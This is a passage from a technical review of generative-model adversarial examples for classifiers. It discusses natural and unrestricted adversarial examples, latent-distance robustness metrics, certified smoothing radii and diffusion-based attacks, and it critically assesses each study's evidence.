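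A generator does not avoid this problem. The search covers only images the generator can produce, so it may miss the unit's true maximum. Recording more images helps in practice, and Xiao and Kreiman point out that the thousands of images tested during a search contain more information than the best one alone. But without assumptions about the unit, no finite set of images determines how it responds to others. Although the theorem rules out a guarantee, visualisations can still be useful. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment did much better with them than with no guide.

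Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to suggest what a unit detects, not to confirm it, and combining them with photographs and other methods. They caution that even this combination may be unreliable, because someone with access to the network can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

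## Natural adversarial examples close to a given input

The search for a natural adversarial example starts from a given input x and looks for the nearest latent code whose image changes a classifier's answer, whereas a search for the image that most activates a unit can start almost anywhere. Zhao and colleagues proposed this method in 2017 because a deployed classifier would hardly ever receive adversarial examples made from pixel noise, and the noise gives little idea of what the classifier relies on. A change such as a thicker pen stroke or a narrower roof is easier to interpret. Searching over codes also makes the method usable for text, where nobody can add barely visible noise to a word.

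### Finding the nearest code

The method needs a collection of unlabelled data and a classifier to query. It first trains a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose training is more stable than that of the original GAN. The discriminator becomes a critic C, which outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability:

$$\min_G \max_C \; \mathbb{E}_x[C(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[C(G(z))].$$

Training the critic widens the gap between its average scores for real and generated images, and training the generator narrows it. An inverter I, which is a type of encoder, then learns two tasks at once, reconstructing real data and recovering the random codes of generated data:

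$$\min_I \; \mathbb{E}_x\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z[\mathcal{L}(z, I(G(z)))].$$

The second term, in which ℒ measures the difference between two codes, keeps the predicted codes close to the normal distribution from which the generator's training codes were drawn. For images, ℒ is the Euclidean distance and λ is 1.

The natural adversarial example for x is then

$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x).$$

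In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call the search a black-box attack because it needs only the classifier's final prediction.

Zhao and colleagues give two search algorithms. The simpler one samples codes in a thin shell around I(x), generates an image from each and runs the classifier on the images. If no code changes the prediction, the search moves outwards to the next shell. Otherwise, it returns the closest code that does. For images, each shell was 0.01 wide and contained 5,000 samples, so a search that ends at a distance of 1.6 generates about 800,000 images.

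The faster algorithm searches from coarse to fine. Suppose it first samples all distances up to 4 and the closest code that changes the answer lies at 2.6. It then samples distances up to 2.6. If that round finds nothing, it samples the outer half, from 1.3 to 2.6. If it finds a code at 1.9, the upper limit falls to 1.9 and the lower limit returns to 0, because an empty round doesn't prove that nothing lies closer. When the two limits almost meet, the algorithm samples thin shells inwards from the best distance and stops after a fixed number of empty ones. It was about four times as fast as the first algorithm and gave similar results.

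Both algorithms give only an upper bound on the smallest change, since random samples can miss a closer code. The error can be large when the code has many dimensions. Suppose the code has 64 numbers and the classifier changes its answer at a flat boundary exactly 1 unit away. A random step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.125 towards the boundary, because most of it goes sideways. With shells 0.01 wide and 5,000 samples in each, the first algorithm would usually not cross the boundary until a distance of about 2. If two classifiers have similarly shaped boundaries, the error affects both about equally and leaves their order unchanged, but real boundaries may differ in shape.

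### Digits, buildings and sentences

Zhao and colleagues compared a random forest of five decision trees with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits. The search changed strokes instead of adding noise. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. The random forest usually misclassified digits after smaller changes than LeNet did.

They also trained a classifier to distinguish churches from towers in 64 by 64 pixel photographs. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower. In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, it changed the answer to "church" by narrowing the tower and turning a woman into a building. The classifier was only 71.3% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Where the search changed a tree into a tower, "tower" may also be the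 correct label.

For text, an autoencoder converts sentences of up to ten words to vectors and back, and the generator and inverter map between these vectors and codes of 100 numbers. Zhao and colleagues applied this to textual entailment, which means classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a man grilling and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. A simple classifier that averages word vectors switched to "entailment" when the second sentence became "The man is walking by the dog". TreeLSTM, the most accurate of three classifiers, switched to "neutral" only when the second sentence became "A man is winning a race".

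In another example, a man is walking among large trees in the first sentence and is lost in the woods in the second. The search changed "in the woods" to "in a bed", and TreeLSTM's answer changed from "neutral" to "contradiction". Most people would probably agree with the new answer.

A translation has no class label, so for Google Translate the researchers wrote tests that a translation either passes or fails. One test looked for English sentences with two verbs, only one of which appeared in the German translation. As of 15 October 2017, the system translated both verbs in a sentence about people sitting in a dim restaurant eating. When the search changed the restaurant to a living room, the translation lost the verb "eating", which became part of a compound noun. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the system often dropped English words ending in -ing, though they show only a few examples.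 Another test looked for sentences whose translation contained "stehen", the German for "to stand". The search changed a sentence about a sitting couple into one about a standing couple, which the system translated correctly. The researchers suggest that such examples could help language learners.

### Latent distance and accuracy

The distance Δz = ‖z\* − I(x)‖ indicates how far the search had to move before the answer changed. Zhao and colleagues averaged it over 100 digits and 1,260 sentences, using the faster algorithm. The fourth column shows how often each classifier needed the largest change of the classifiers compared on the same input.

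| Task | Classifier | Mean Δz | Largest change | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 1.24 | 22% | 90.45% |
| Digits | LeNet | 1.61 | 78% | 98.71% |
| Entailment | Averaged word vectors | 0.12 | 15% | 62.04% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 0.14 | 18% | 69.60% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 66% | 89.04% |

More accurate classifiers needed larger changes in both tasks. To test this more widely, the researchers trained 80 digit classifiers with different layer sizes, regularisation and amounts of training data, and again found a strong correlation between accuracy and mean distance. They suggest using the distance to compare classifiers when no labelled test data are available.

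A pilot study compared the distances with people's impressions. For 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question, people said 88% of the images found for the random forest looked handwritten, against 71% for LeNet. They judged the random forest's image closer to the original 87% of the time. For 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question, they judged 86% of the sentences found for the LSTM to be grammatical, against 78% for TreeLSTM. In both tasks, the more accurate classifier's examples looked less natural. Participants were not asked which digit they saw, so the study doesn't show how many of the images were real mistakes by the classifier.

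### Whether the distance measures robustness

Zhao and colleagues treat a larger distance as a sign of a more robust classifier, but the distance also depends on the generator. If every number in the code were doubled and the generator halved them first, the images would be the same but all distances would double. Distances are therefore comparable only within one latent space, and the table doesn't show that digit classifiers are more robust than entailment classifiers. Another generator could even reverse the ranking of two classifiers if it could produce the images that one misclassifies but not those that the other does.

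The inverter adds error because the search starts from a reconstruction of the input, not the input itself. In the two-pixel example, G(z) = (z, 2z) and the classifier outputs B when the pixels sum to 9 or more. The photograph (5, 4.3) sums to 9.3, so the classifier labels it B. Its best code is 2.72, but the reconstruction, (2.72, 5.44), sums to 8.16 and is labelled A. The label has therefore changed before the search moves any distance from the starting code, however robust the classifier is. Zhao and colleagues found that refining the inverter's code by optimisation improved their adversarial examples.

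A classifier with a large distance can also be wrong. Suppose people see class A in the two-pixel images up to z = 4, and the starting code is 2.6. A classifier that switches to B at z = 3 has a distance of 0.4 and is wrong between 3 and 4. One that agrees with people has a distance of 1.4. One that switches at z = 5 scores best of the three, at 2.4, but is wrong between 4 and 5. A classifier that always answers A would have an infinite distance.

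Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small changes preserve the class, and that large ones sometimes don't. They reply that pixel methods have the same problem when they add a lot of noise, and that the classifiers for which the class changes need much larger changes than others, so the distance still ranks them correctly. This argument doesn't justify calling every result an adversarial example, but it is a reasonable defence of the ranking as long as the classifiers are less accurate than people and respond to real changes of class. That was probably true of most of the 80 classifiers.

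### How often people still see the original class

Later work on software testing checked the labels directly. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) reports that images from generative models can pass automatic validity checks and still be unrecognisable to people or show a different class. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). They started from generated images that a classifier labelled correctly and used a genetic algorithm to change the latent codes until the classifier's label changed. Two people from a pool of 364 assessors then looked at each misclassified image.

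The table shows the results for the larger of two step sizes. An image counts as valid if both people saw something that belongs to the task, such as a digit.

| Images | Misclassified, GAN | Valid | Valid with original class | Same for diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96 | 67 | 42 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 83 | 30 | 15 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 69 | 22 | 5 | 37 of 87 |
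| ImageNet, teddy bears | 85 | 71 | 23 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 99 | 86 | 44 | 63 of 73 |

In every row, fewer than half of the GAN's misclassified images counted as valid pictures of the original class, although these GANs also received a class label, which stayed fixed during the search. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, did much better on photographs and worse on digits. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because Maryam and colleagues left out images on which the two people disagreed about validity. Their search also stopped at the first misclassified image instead of looking for the nearest, so it may have moved farther than necessary. But they found no clear evidence that larger steps produced fewer valid images. With teddy bears, for example, the GAN produced 23 valid images with either step size.

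One way to preserve the class is to train a separate generator for each class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) trains an encoder and a decoder per class and uses the decoder as the generator. A decoder trained only on fives should not turn a 5 into a 6. This depends on the quality of the decoder, and some of the generated letters were misshapen.

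### Gradient searches on larger images

Stutz and colleagues also used gradients instead of random samples, to search for the change to the code that most increases the classifier's training loss while keeping every number in the code within 0.3 of its original value. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. For letters in 1,000 fonts, they knew exactly how each image was made, so they could also measure how far an ordinary adversarial example lies from the nearest genuine letter. That letter was almost always the original image, so the adversarial noise had moved the image nearly straight out of the set of possible letters.

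Stutz and colleagues argue from this that the two kinds of example reveal different faults. A misclassified image that could have come from the data is an ordinary test error that the test set did not include. A more accurate classifier should therefore be more resistant to such images, as Zhao and colleagues found, but it need not be more resistant to pixel noise.

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, compared the two kinds of robustness on faces and scenes of 128 by 128 pixels, as well as on digits. They used one generative model per class. For a reconstruction with code z₀ and class i, their search minimises

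$$s_i(G_i(z_1 + \delta)) - \max_{j \ne i} s_j(G_i(z_1 + \delta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| / \sqrt{n} \le \rho,$$

where G_i is the model for class i, s_j is the classifier's score for class j, and n is the number of dimensions. A negative result means a wrong answer. To approximate the smallest change, the search repeats with smaller limits ρ or starts at zero and takes small steps.

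The starting point z₁ is the original code divided by √(1 + ε²). This shrinks the code to compensate for the length that the change δ usually adds. If δ were random noise of the corresponding size, z₁ + δ would have the same distribution as the codes used in training.

For each task, one of the five classifiers was trained normally and another was trained on images with visible noise. The table gives the average smallest change that fooled each of them, per pixel value and per number in the code (with ε = 0.5).

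| Task | Training | Accuracy | Pixel change | Latent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, male or female | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| Faces, male or female | With noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| Bedrooms or churches | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| Bedrooms or churches | With noise | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 |

Training with noise made the classifiers three to five times as hard to fool by changing pixels, but slightly easier to fool by changing latent codes. Across all five classifiers, latent distance on faces and scenes increased with accuracy but not with pixel robustness, which fits Stutz and colleagues' argument. On digits, however, pixel and latent robustness increased together.

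The digit results also show how much the distance depends on the set-up. In Zhao and colleagues' units, Buzhinsky and colleagues' five digit classifiers had mean distances of about 2.4 to 2.7, compared with 1.61 for Zhao and colleagues' LeNet, although accuracies were similar and both studies used codes of 64 numbers. Buzhinsky and colleagues used a gradient search, which should find shorter distances than Zhao and colleagues' random sampling. Their distances were probably longer because a generator for a single digit cannot turn it into another digit. They note that the changes were so large that the codes left the region in which the generator had trained.

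On faces and scenes, the changes they found looked smaller than those in Zhao and colleagues' examples. But about half of the altered faces had visible artefacts at ε = 0.5, so the classifier may sometimes have reacted to a flaw in the generator. The gradient search can also stop at a local minimum, so its result is another upper bound.

### A guaranteed minimum distance

A lower bound is possible for a modified classifier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, apply randomised smoothing to latent codes. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the code many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the two most frequent answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change to the code shorter than

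$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.13. In practice, 1,000 noisy samples provide cautious estimates of the probabilities, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. It applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original one.

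Zhang and colleagues used this to compare ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which predict attributes that people can name and then derive the class from them. On 200 species of birds, the ordinary classifier generally had the larger radius. On an easier set of ten classes, both classifiers were always right and had nearly identical radii at every noise level, so the measure did not distinguish them. All the test images came from the generator, and the results may differ for real photographs that the generator cannot produce.

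Generators have also been used to defend classifiers. *Defense-GAN* (2018) replaces each input with the closest image it can find in the generator's range before classifying it, which should remove adversarial noise. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found misclassified images within that range, which even a perfect search would leave unchanged. It also notes that nobody had shown the defence to work on CIFAR-10.

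### Unaltered photographs with the same name

The term "natural adversarial example" can also mean a real, unmodified photograph that a classifier gets wrong, as in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). Hendrycks and colleagues built their dataset, ImageNet-A, by downloading photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, deleting those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and selecting clear pictures from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs and kept 80.

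The finished set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2% of them correctly in 2019, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reached at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

The photographs in ImageNet-A are "natural" in the sense that a camera took them, whereas Zhao and colleagues use the word for pictures that come from a generator trained on real data and lie close to a given input. A generator's artefacts can't be why a classifier gets an ImageNet-A photograph wrong, and people have checked the photographs' labels. But such a photograph has no correctly classified counterpart that differs in only a few respects, so it is harder to tell which feature caused the mistake.

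## Adversarial examples generated from scratch

A search for misclassified images can also start without an input image. Song and colleagues choose a class, say the digit 3, draw a random code, and change it until the target classifier misclassifies the generated 3. They had in mind an attacker who can make the whole object. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put stickers on an existing sign, or manufacture a new one with a different font or size that people still recognise.

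### A definition without a distance

Let O be the set of images that look real to people, and o(x) the label that people give to an image x in O. For a classifier f, Song and colleagues define the unrestricted adversarial examples as

$$\{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

An ordinary adversarial example has to meet further conditions. There must be a test image x′ such that

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x).$$

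The first definition requires only the final inequality, so every small-perturbation example is also an unrestricted one. The reverse is not true, because a misclassified image may be far from every test image. Real photographs that a classifier misclassifies, such as those in ImageNet-A, also fit the broader definition.

Without x′, someone has to look at the new image x to determine o(x). When x differs from x′ by a change too small to see, people give x the same label as x′, and the dataset already contains that label.

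### The three terms of the loss

The search uses an AC-GAN, whose generator takes a class y as well as a code z. A second classifier C trains alongside the generator and learns to recognise the class of real and generated images. To find an image x = G(z, y_s) of class y_s that f labels y_t, the search minimises

$$-\log f(y_t \mid x) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{j} \max(0,\, d_j - \epsilon) - \lambda_2 \log C(y_s \mid x).$$

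The first term falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second keeps the m numbers of the code near a random starting code z⁰. d_j is how far the j-th number has moved from its starting value, and the term is zero unless one of these distances exceeds ε. Without this second term, the search might end at the same image every time. The third term rises when C no longer assigns the image to the intended class.

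The two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 2z) shows how much the search result depends on the weights. Suppose f gives label B a probability of 1/(1 + e^(9 − s)), where s is the sum of the pixels, so its label changes from A to B at z = 3. People see A up to z = 4. The search starts at z⁰ = 2 with ε = 0.1 and no third term. With λ₁ = 2 it stops at z = 2.77, where f still labels the image A. With λ₁ = 1 it stops at 3.23, which gives an adversarial example because f labels the image B while people still see A. With λ₁ = 0.1 it stops at 4.12, where people also see B and f's label is correct. The first two terms contain no information about where people start to see B.

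The third term is meant to supply it, using C's judgement in place of people's. This works only if C and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume but do not test. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) object that C's agreement can't ensure the image looks realistic to people. Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in all their experiments on handwritten digits, so those results used only the first two terms. For house numbers and faces, they gave both penalties a positive weight.

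A variant also adds a little noise to the picture:

$$x = G(z, y_s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau).$$

The search adjusts τ, which has one entry per pixel value, and tanh keeps each change below ε_attack. The ordinary pixel attack is a special case of this variant in which the "generator" is a list of test images, z is a position in the list, λ₁ is infinite and λ₂ = 0. The infinite λ₁ prevents the search from switching to another image, so only the noise can change.

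### Two certified classifiers

For their main test, Song and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers that come with mathematical guarantees, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. They generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit for each classifier, accepting any wrong answer. Five online workers labelled each image with a digit, or with "N/A" if it showed none, and the majority answer counted as the true label. On real digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

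The table shows the percentage of images that kept their intended label.

| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier | Kolter and Wong's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All digits | 86.6 | 88.8 |

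If a search fails, the program draws a new code and tries again, so every image in the table had already fooled its classifier. The figures that Song and colleagues call success rates therefore don't measure the share of searches that fooled the classifier.

If an attack changes each pixel of a real image by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantees limit its success to at most 35.0% of images for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. The generated images don't contradict this, because the certificates don't cover images farther away. A misclassified 3 must differ by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel from every real 3 that has a certificate, or the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

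An attacker could also leave the certified region by adding stronger noise. When Song and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes to 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second, a standard pixel attack succeeded on 86.0% and 83.5% of images. But people who saw one of these images next to a real digit picked out the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. They picked out images from the latent search less often, 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, though still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

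Classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks did no better. People confirmed the intended label of 85.2% of the handwritten digits, 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces made to fool three of these classifiers. The task for faces was to label them as male or female. Most of the confirmed digits fooled only the network they were made for. Other digit classifiers labelled 77% to 95% of them correctly, or 63% to 85% when the search had also added noise.

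### Why the digit 1 lost its label

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that the intended label will usually stay correct during the search. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, so each pixel depends on only a few inputs, and a small change to the latent code should not alter it much. A classifier combines many pixels into a few scores, so small changes can add up. If f's prediction differs from the generator's intended class, f is more likely to be wrong than the generator. The proof covers random linear maps with independent, bounded entries, and Song and colleagues concede that extending it to real networks is not rigorous.

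The digit 1 is an exception. Fewer than half of the intended 1s still looked like 1s to the labellers against the first classifier, and only 57.3% did against the second. This digit accounts for almost 40% of all the images that labellers no longer recognised as the intended digit. Without it, the averages would be 90.8% and 92.3%.

A likely reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, which leaves few ways to vary it. If a classifier correctly labels nearly every legible 1, the search can lower the loss only by producing something else. Adding a short bar at the top turns a 1 into a 7, the digit with the next-lowest rates. When the labellers saw a 7 and the classifier predicted 7, the classifier was right and the search had found no mistake. The published rates don't separate such cases from illegible images. They also don't include a baseline for how often people recognise ordinary 1s from the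 same generator, so some of the unrecognisable images may be due to the generator rather than the search.

A majority vote also hides disagreement. All five labellers agreed on only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets. Many of the remaining images may be ambiguous, in which case whether the classifier made a mistake is partly a matter of opinion.

### Evolving codes against a classifier

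In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) searched for misclassified images without using gradients. They evolved codes for two GANs that take a class label, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They ran the search 30 times for each class, each time for 400 generations, with a population of 50 codes for digits or 100 for photographs.

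They compared two fitness functions, both of which the search maximises. Let k be the intended class, c_j the probability that the classifier gives to class j, and c₍₁₎ and c₍₂₎ the two highest probabilities. Then

$$f_1 = 1 - c_{(1)}, \qquad f_2 = 1 - (c_{(1)} - c_{(2)}) + (1 - c_k).$$

The first function rewards uncertainty of any kind. The second rewards a close contest between the two leading classes and a low probability for the intended one. For an image that should show a 3, some possible outputs would score as follows:

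| Classifier's output | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% 3, 1% 9 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 99% 9, 1% 3 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 51% 9, 49% 3 | 0.49 | 1.49 |
| 50% 9, 50% 5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With f₁, a confident mistake scores no better than a confident correct answer, so, unsurprisingly, the search found more misclassified images with f₂. Of all the digits generated during the search, 35% were misclassified with f₂ and 24% with f₁. For photographs, the figures were 75% and 58%. With f₂, about 72% of the intended 3s were misclassified but only about 1% of the intended 9s. A local search with the same number of images and the same fitness function also did fairly well, but evolution found 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified photographs.

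Neither function rewards an image for looking like the intended class, so an illegible smudge could score well on both. Only the GAN's class label makes this less likely. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the generated images, but they don't say who labelled the images or how, and they give no figures. The digits alone numbered 1.5 million, so it is unlikely that anyone looked at each one.

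The success rates are therefore upper limits on the share of real adversarial examples. When Maryam and colleagues checked another CIFAR-10 GAN, only 5 of 69 misclassified images were valid pictures of the original class. If the same share applied here, the 75% would shrink to about 5%. The GANs and searches differ, so the true figure could be much higher, but the paper does not rule out 5%. The conclusion that object classifiers are more vulnerable than digit classifiers is uncertain for the same reason, since the photographs may have been harder for anyone to recognise.

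### Using only the classifier's decision

Both fitness functions need the classifier's probabilities. The attack in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) needs only the predicted label, though its search starts from photographs. An encoder finds StyleGAN2 codes in W+ for two faces, one of the person to be imitated and one of somebody else. The search starts at the first code and moves towards the second, but only through codes whose images the classifier still labels as the first person. It ends with a face that should look like the second person and have the first person's label.

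This took up to 20,000 queries per image. The success rate is 100% by construction, because the search never accepts a code with another label. The search can still fail to produce a face that resembles the second person, and Na and colleagues measured this resemblance with automatic similarity scores rather than human judges. With fewer than 5,000 queries, their faces were more similar to the second person than those from a comparable pixel attack, but with 20,000 queries on the identity task, the pixel attack did better.

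They also generated 80,000 random faces and ran them through a classifier trained on 307 celebrities. It assigned at least one face to each of 305 of those celebrities. They do not count these faces as adversarial examples, since a face with a celebrity's label may look like that celebrity.

Wang and colleagues retrain a copy of the generator instead of searching for each adversarial example. The retraining keeps the copy's images close to the original generator's while making the target classifier mislabel them, so any random code should then give a misclassified image. Their method produced 1,000 digits in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took at least two and a half minutes. It also fooled the classifier more often in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. They use example pictures to assess realism, and mark some from both methods as unrealistic.

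### Training on the generated mistakes

One remedy for a classifier that gets generated images wrong is to add them to its training set with their intended labels. The classifier then handles similar images much better, but reports conflict on how this affects its accuracy on ordinary, "clean" images. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that clean accuracy fell after training on images from Song and colleagues' search but rose slightly after training on images from their own StyleGAN-based method.

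| Source of added images | Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on adversarial images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' search | MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 84.5% |
| Song and colleagues' search | House numbers | 97.8% | 96.4% | 86.4% |
| Song and colleagues' search | CelebA faces | 98.0% | 96.9% | 85.9% |
| StyleGAN method | LSUN scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 78.4% |
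| StyleGAN method | CelebA-HQ faces | 95.7% | 96.2% | 83.6% |
| StyleGAN method | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 76.4% |

The StyleGAN method starts from a random generated image and changes its style settings or noise maps in small steps until the classifier makes a mistake. To avoid training on unrealistic images, Poursaeed and colleagues kept only those that needed fewer than ten steps. Song and colleagues' program runs a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500, before it checks the classifier's output, so it can continue well past the first mistake.

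Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that the older images are harmful because forcing two classifiers to disagree lowers image quality. This can't explain the result on MNIST if they kept Song and colleagues' settings, which switch the second classifier off for digits. Wrong labels are another possible cause. Song and colleagues' labellers rejected the intended label for roughly 9 to 16% of images, depending on the dataset, so a classifier trained on the older images may learn to label some 7s as 1s. For the StyleGAN images, a majority of three labellers confirmed 99.2% of the labels.

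The comparison doesn't isolate either cause, because the datasets and generators differ too. A digit classifier that is already 99.5% accurate also has much less room to improve than one at 88.9%. The gains are small, at 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. A useful control would add the same number of generated images without selecting the ones the classifier gets wrong. Poursaeed and colleagues report that, in one such comparison, an earlier method that trained on StyleGAN images could do worse than random sampling.

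There is stronger evidence that training helps against other attacks. On scenes, the StyleGAN-trained classifier averaged 42.1% accuracy against four kinds of attack it had not trained on, including recoloured and geometrically distorted images. A classifier trained on pixel attacks averaged 13.0% against the kinds it had not trained on. It was still better against pixel attacks, with 56.7% accuracy compared with 39.4% for the StyleGAN-trained classifier.

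### Diffusion models and the missing label check

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in this work too. They produce better pictures, and because they build an image in many steps, a classifier can influence each one. AdvDiff, a 2024 method, adds the target classifier's gradient for a wrong label ỹ to the ordinary update for the true class y:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) + s\, \nabla \log p(\tilde y \mid x_t).$$

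Here x_t is the noisy image and s sets the strength of the attack. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also adds such a gradient at each step.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found that this approach produces images that hardly differ from those the diffusion model would have made without the attack. In effect, the classifier's gradient adds the familiar barely visible noise to a generated picture. To avoid this, *NatADiff* steers towards the overlap between two classes. If the true class is "burger" and the wrong one "banana", part of the guidance comes from the prompt "banana and burger". The method also averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, because fine noise tends to lose its effect when an image is shifted or cropped.

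Collins and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, letting the method choose a wrong class similar to the true one. The ResNet-50 misclassified 99.3% of the generated images. Eight other classifiers misclassified 45 to 72% of the same images, compared with 30 to 44% of images made with AdvDiff's approach and 3 to 11% of ordinary photographs. The researchers take this as evidence that the classifiers share a weakness, such as relying on the same misleading details.

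But classifiers would also agree if the image no longer showed the true class. A picture halfway between a burger and a banana may have no single correct label, and steering towards the overlap makes such pictures more likely. Other classifiers misclassified even AdvDiff's barely altered images far more often than photographs, which suggests some generated pictures are hard to classify without any attack. Collins and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success and judge quality by automatic measures. They acknowledge that visible flaws inflated the success rate in one experiment, where they attacked a large vision transformer with randomly chosen wrong classes.

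Better generators can make valid images more common, as Maryam and colleagues found for photographs but not for digits. People still need to judge the images, and automatic measures are a poor substitute. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 participants rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested three attacks that recolour photographs and three that alter them with diffusion models. To pass, an attack's images had to score within 0.2 of real photographs, and all six attacks failed. The best, a diffusion method, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real photographs in the same experiment. The recolouring attack that people found least convincing ranked first on a combined score from eight automatic measures.

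This study attacked a classifier trained to resist small changes, which may have forced the attacks to make larger ones. Fazlija and colleagues left out images generated from scratch because their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires an original photograph. They asked participants whether an image looked modified, not what it showed. Those are separate questions, since an obviously artificial picture can still clearly show a burger and a realistic one can show a banana instead. Testing one attack this way costs about £215, mostly in payments to some 50 participants, so asking people to name the class in a sample of generated images should not be expensive either.

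## Finding features that a classifier wrongly associates with a class

Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2021), in *One Thing to Fool Them All*, looked for a visible feature that causes the same mistake in many photographs. If adding the feature to almost any picture of a bee makes a classifier label it a fly, the classifier has probably learned to associate that feature with flies. Later papers call such features robust feature-level adversaries. A search that starts from one photograph or one random code produces only one misclassified image, and researchers then have to guess which part of it caused the mistake.

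### Searching for one feature across many images

The search keeps BigGAN's weights fixed and changes the activations of an internal layer instead of the latent code. In the simplest version, the generator produces a small square patch, and the program pastes it over a sixteenth of a photograph. Another version changes a block of activations while BigGAN generates a complete image, so the feature appears as part of the scene. The program can also cut out the 10% of pixels that changed most and paste that shape into other images.

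All versions look for the change δ to the activations that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L_{CE}(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y) + L_{reg}(A(x,\delta,t,l))\big].$$

Here A inserts the feature into the image x at position l after a transformation t, such as a rotation, blur or colour shift. C is the target classifier, y is the wrong class, and L_CE is the negative log of the probability that C assigns to y.

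Averaging the loss over images, positions and transformations favours features that work everywhere. Suppose one patch gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 in three photographs and 0.001 in a fourth, while another gives it 0.5 in all four. The first patch has the higher average probability, but its average loss is 1.73, compared with 0.69 for the second.

The other term, L_reg, keeps the feature realistic and unlike the target class. For the feature P on its own, cut out and enlarged, its main parts are

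$$L_D(P) + H[C'(P)] - L_{CE}(C'(P),\, y).$$

The first part is high when BigGAN's discriminator rates P as fake. The second is the output entropy of another classifier, C′, which is low when C′ confidently assigns P to a single class. The third falls as C′ gives the wrong class y a lower probability. One resulting patch looked like a crane but made the target classifier label a photograph of sunglasses as a pufferfish. For C′, Casper and colleagues used two networks trained to resist pixel attacks, and they found the resulting pictures easier to interpret.

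To study the classifier, they left these terms out, so the search could also return features typical of the target class. It produced stripes like those on a barber's pole for "barbershop", which is a reasonable association, but it also produced light-coloured skin for "bikini", which the classifier should not associate with that class.

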